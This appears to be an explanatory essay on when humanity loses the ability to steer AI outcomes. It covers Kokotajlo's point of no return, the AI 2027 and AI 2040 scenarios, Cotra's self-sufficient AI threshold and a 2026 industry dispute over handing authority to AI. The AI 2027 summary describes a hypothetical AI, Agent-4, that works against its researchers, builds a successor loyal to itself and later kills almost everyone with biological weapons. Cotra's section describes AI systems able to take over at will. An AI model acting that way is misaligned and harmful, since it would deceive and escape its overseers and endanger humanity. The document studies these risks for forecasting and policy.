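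Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, thinks forecasters should try to date the point of no return instead of AGI. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) defines this point as the day when people who work to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might come years before anyone deploys superhuman AGI or the world economy starts to double every four years. Similarly, a loaded tanker may need a couple of miles to stop, so its captain's last chance to avoid a reef comes well before the ship reaches it.

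Kokotajlo gives three examples of how this could happen:

- A company is about to deploy a superhuman AI that nobody knows how to align, and rivals are so close behind that stopping the company would only change who goes first.
- Narrower AI systems become so valuable throughout the economy that political and commercial pressure prevents a change of course, while safety research falls behind.
- AI tools for persuasion split the public into such entrenched camps that serious discussion of the danger becomes impossible.

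The argument matters to people choosing a career. A student who expects AGI in 2040 might plan to spend ten years becoming an expert in AI safety. If the point of no return comes in 2033, most of the benefit of that training will come too late.

For anyone who wants to influence the outcome, the date of the point of no return matters more than the date of AGI, but it is much harder to check. Whether people can still change course depends on what would happen if they tried, and no test can settle that at the time. A forecasting question about it would therefore have no clear resolution criteria. Kokotajlo also concedes that people might lose influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun, in which case the point of no return has no precise date. Some people may also lose influence before others, since a president could still stop an AI project long after voters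 had lost any say in it.

### Turning points in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*

*AI 2027* has two endings, which depend on whether a committee of company leaders and American officials decides in October 2027 to keep using Agent-4, the company's most capable AI. The committee faces this choice because researchers have found signs that Agent-4 is working against them.

In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because it fears losing to China. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and within months officials rely on the successor's advice for most important decisions. For about the next two years people are unable to change course, though life improves for most of that time. In 2030, once robots can run the economy, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

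In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and builds systems whose reasoning people can follow. People survive and become rich, but a very small group controls the most powerful technology in history. Only that group can still change course, so everyone else depends on it to choose well.

*AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026) recommends a plan rather than predicting what will happen. In this "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments make an agreement that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. They use the extra time to solve alignment and spread the benefits of AI widely, and try to keep the process reversible.

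| Scenario | What people would notice | When they can no longer change course |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Many small losses over years | No single moment, but perhaps once governments need citizens for neither money nor force |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Mass deaths in 2030 | Around the end of 2027, when Agent-4's successor takes over its work |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Peace and rapid growth | For the public, around 2028, when a small committee controls superintelligence |
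| *AI 2040* | Superintelligence in 2040 | Probably when the two governments allow superintelligence |

The last row may be too hopeful. Even under Plan A, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. If people's influence depends on demand for their labour, as Kulveit and colleagues think, most of that influence could be gone at least five years before superintelligence arrives. Plan A therefore relies on laws and elections to keep people in charge without the influence they had through their labour.

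Detailed scenarios can show that a chain of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. They are still useful for comparing dates, because a reader can see when the last real choice occurs in each one. In the race ending, a forecaster who watched for violence would date the loss of that choice more than two years late.

### An AI population that needs nobody

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers the argument over whether AGI already exists unproductive. She proposes a more concrete threshold, the point at which a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without any people. In January 2026 she thought this was plausible within five to ten years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she called it more likely than not within ten.

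Software can copy itself in seconds, so nearly all the difficulty of sustaining a population of AI systems is physical. Chips wear out. If they last five years on average, a population that runs on ten million chips needs two million new ones a year to stay the same size. Making them requires chip factories and the precision machines and very pure chemicals those factories use. It also requires power stations, mines, refineries, transport, and robots to build and repair all of this, including the robots themselves. A single gap in this supply chain would eventually shut the AI systems down. If they could make everything except one kind of lens for the machines that print chips, they could not replace worn-out chips once the spare lenses ran out.

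No one can directly test whether AI could sustain itself without humans, but a company could run a partial test by sealing off an industrial zone, keeping all staff out and recording every part and repair that had to come from outside. Economists could also estimate how many hours of human work go into each new chip, from mining the raw materials onward. If that number fell from 100 hours to one, AI would be close to self-sufficient, though the last hour might be the hardest to remove.

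Cotra suggests easier milestones of this kind, based on how many people it takes to sustain a given number of AI systems and whether those people need expertise or can simply follow the AI's instructions. She expects one or more of these to matter more for policy, because full self-sufficiency would come late.

It would come late because digging mines and laying cables takes physical work as well as thinking. A new chip factory takes years to build, and even an AI that outdid every scientist would have to start with the factories and robots that already existed. It could design better ones, but for some time it would need people to build them. Electricians and miners might be in great demand even after nobody needs human researchers.

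Cotra told Asterisk that AI systems seem to need self-sufficiency to drive humanity fully extinct, presumably because they would otherwise destroy their own supply of chips and power. The AI in the race ending waits for the robots for this reason. But people could lose control much earlier, while AI still needed them, just as factory workers keep a company going without deciding what it makes.

In another post, Ajeya Cotra describes a stage well beyond bare self-sufficiency. People would be "worse than useless" at achieving any physical goal that an outsider could measure, and every country would rely on a fully automated military. AI systems could then easily take over if they wanted to, and people's remaining influence would depend entirely on what those systems wanted.

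### The dispute of November 2026

In all these accounts, people lose power by accident, under pressure or to a deceptive AI. In autumn 2026, people in the AI industry argued publicly about giving it up deliberately.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the AI industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He urged the audience to reject it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry agree the outcome is inevitable, not that it is good. Ball (2026) published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus*, as his own view rather than OpenAI's. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man at a large AI company who fits Ball's account. The man expected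 a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently, which he did not prefer but thought much better than everyone dying.

On 25 November the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills 2026). It reported that some Anthropic employees go further and think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills's sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how common the view is. She also cited remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he told *The New York Times* that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

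Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that he accused Axios of blurring the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a whole task. He opposes AI governing society. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying it is "clearly desirable in many cases" for AI to complete whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer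 drug or writing software. He would still consider slowing or stopping automation that threatened severe job losses or let AI build its successors without adequate human supervision.

Axios stood by its report. Amodei cited earlier essays and interviews in which he defended democratic oversight, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks on handing decisions to AI.

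Amodei's distinction is clear for any one task. The passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, and a regulator still decides whether patients may take a drug that AI designed. The distinction becomes less clear as AI takes on more tasks, because governing consists largely of tasks, such as drafting laws, assessing taxes and deciding where to send the police. A minister might approve every draft the AI produces because its drafts are always better than her staff's. She would still hold the office, and no single approval would count as handing over the government, though many together might.

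Asking whether people could take a task back can sharpen the distinction. If self-driving cars stopped working in a country where nobody had driven for thirty years, the country would have trouble, but its citizens could learn to drive again within months. It would have far more trouble if no official knew how to write a budget. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. If that happened, people could keep all their legal powers but be unable to use them.

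Amodei also complained that his rivals repeat slogans such as "human control and agency" without changing their products. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, was more definite, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But applying such a limit would require measuring AI against people, and the scoring schemes for AGI show how much the result depends on who chooses the tasks and weights.

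The denials did not persuade everyone. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that a handover is unpopular but have no better plan. Every alternative he has seen looks worse or unstable to him, except not building superintelligent AI at all. Plan A would delay that choice for ten years, but the governments in it still build superintelligence in the end.
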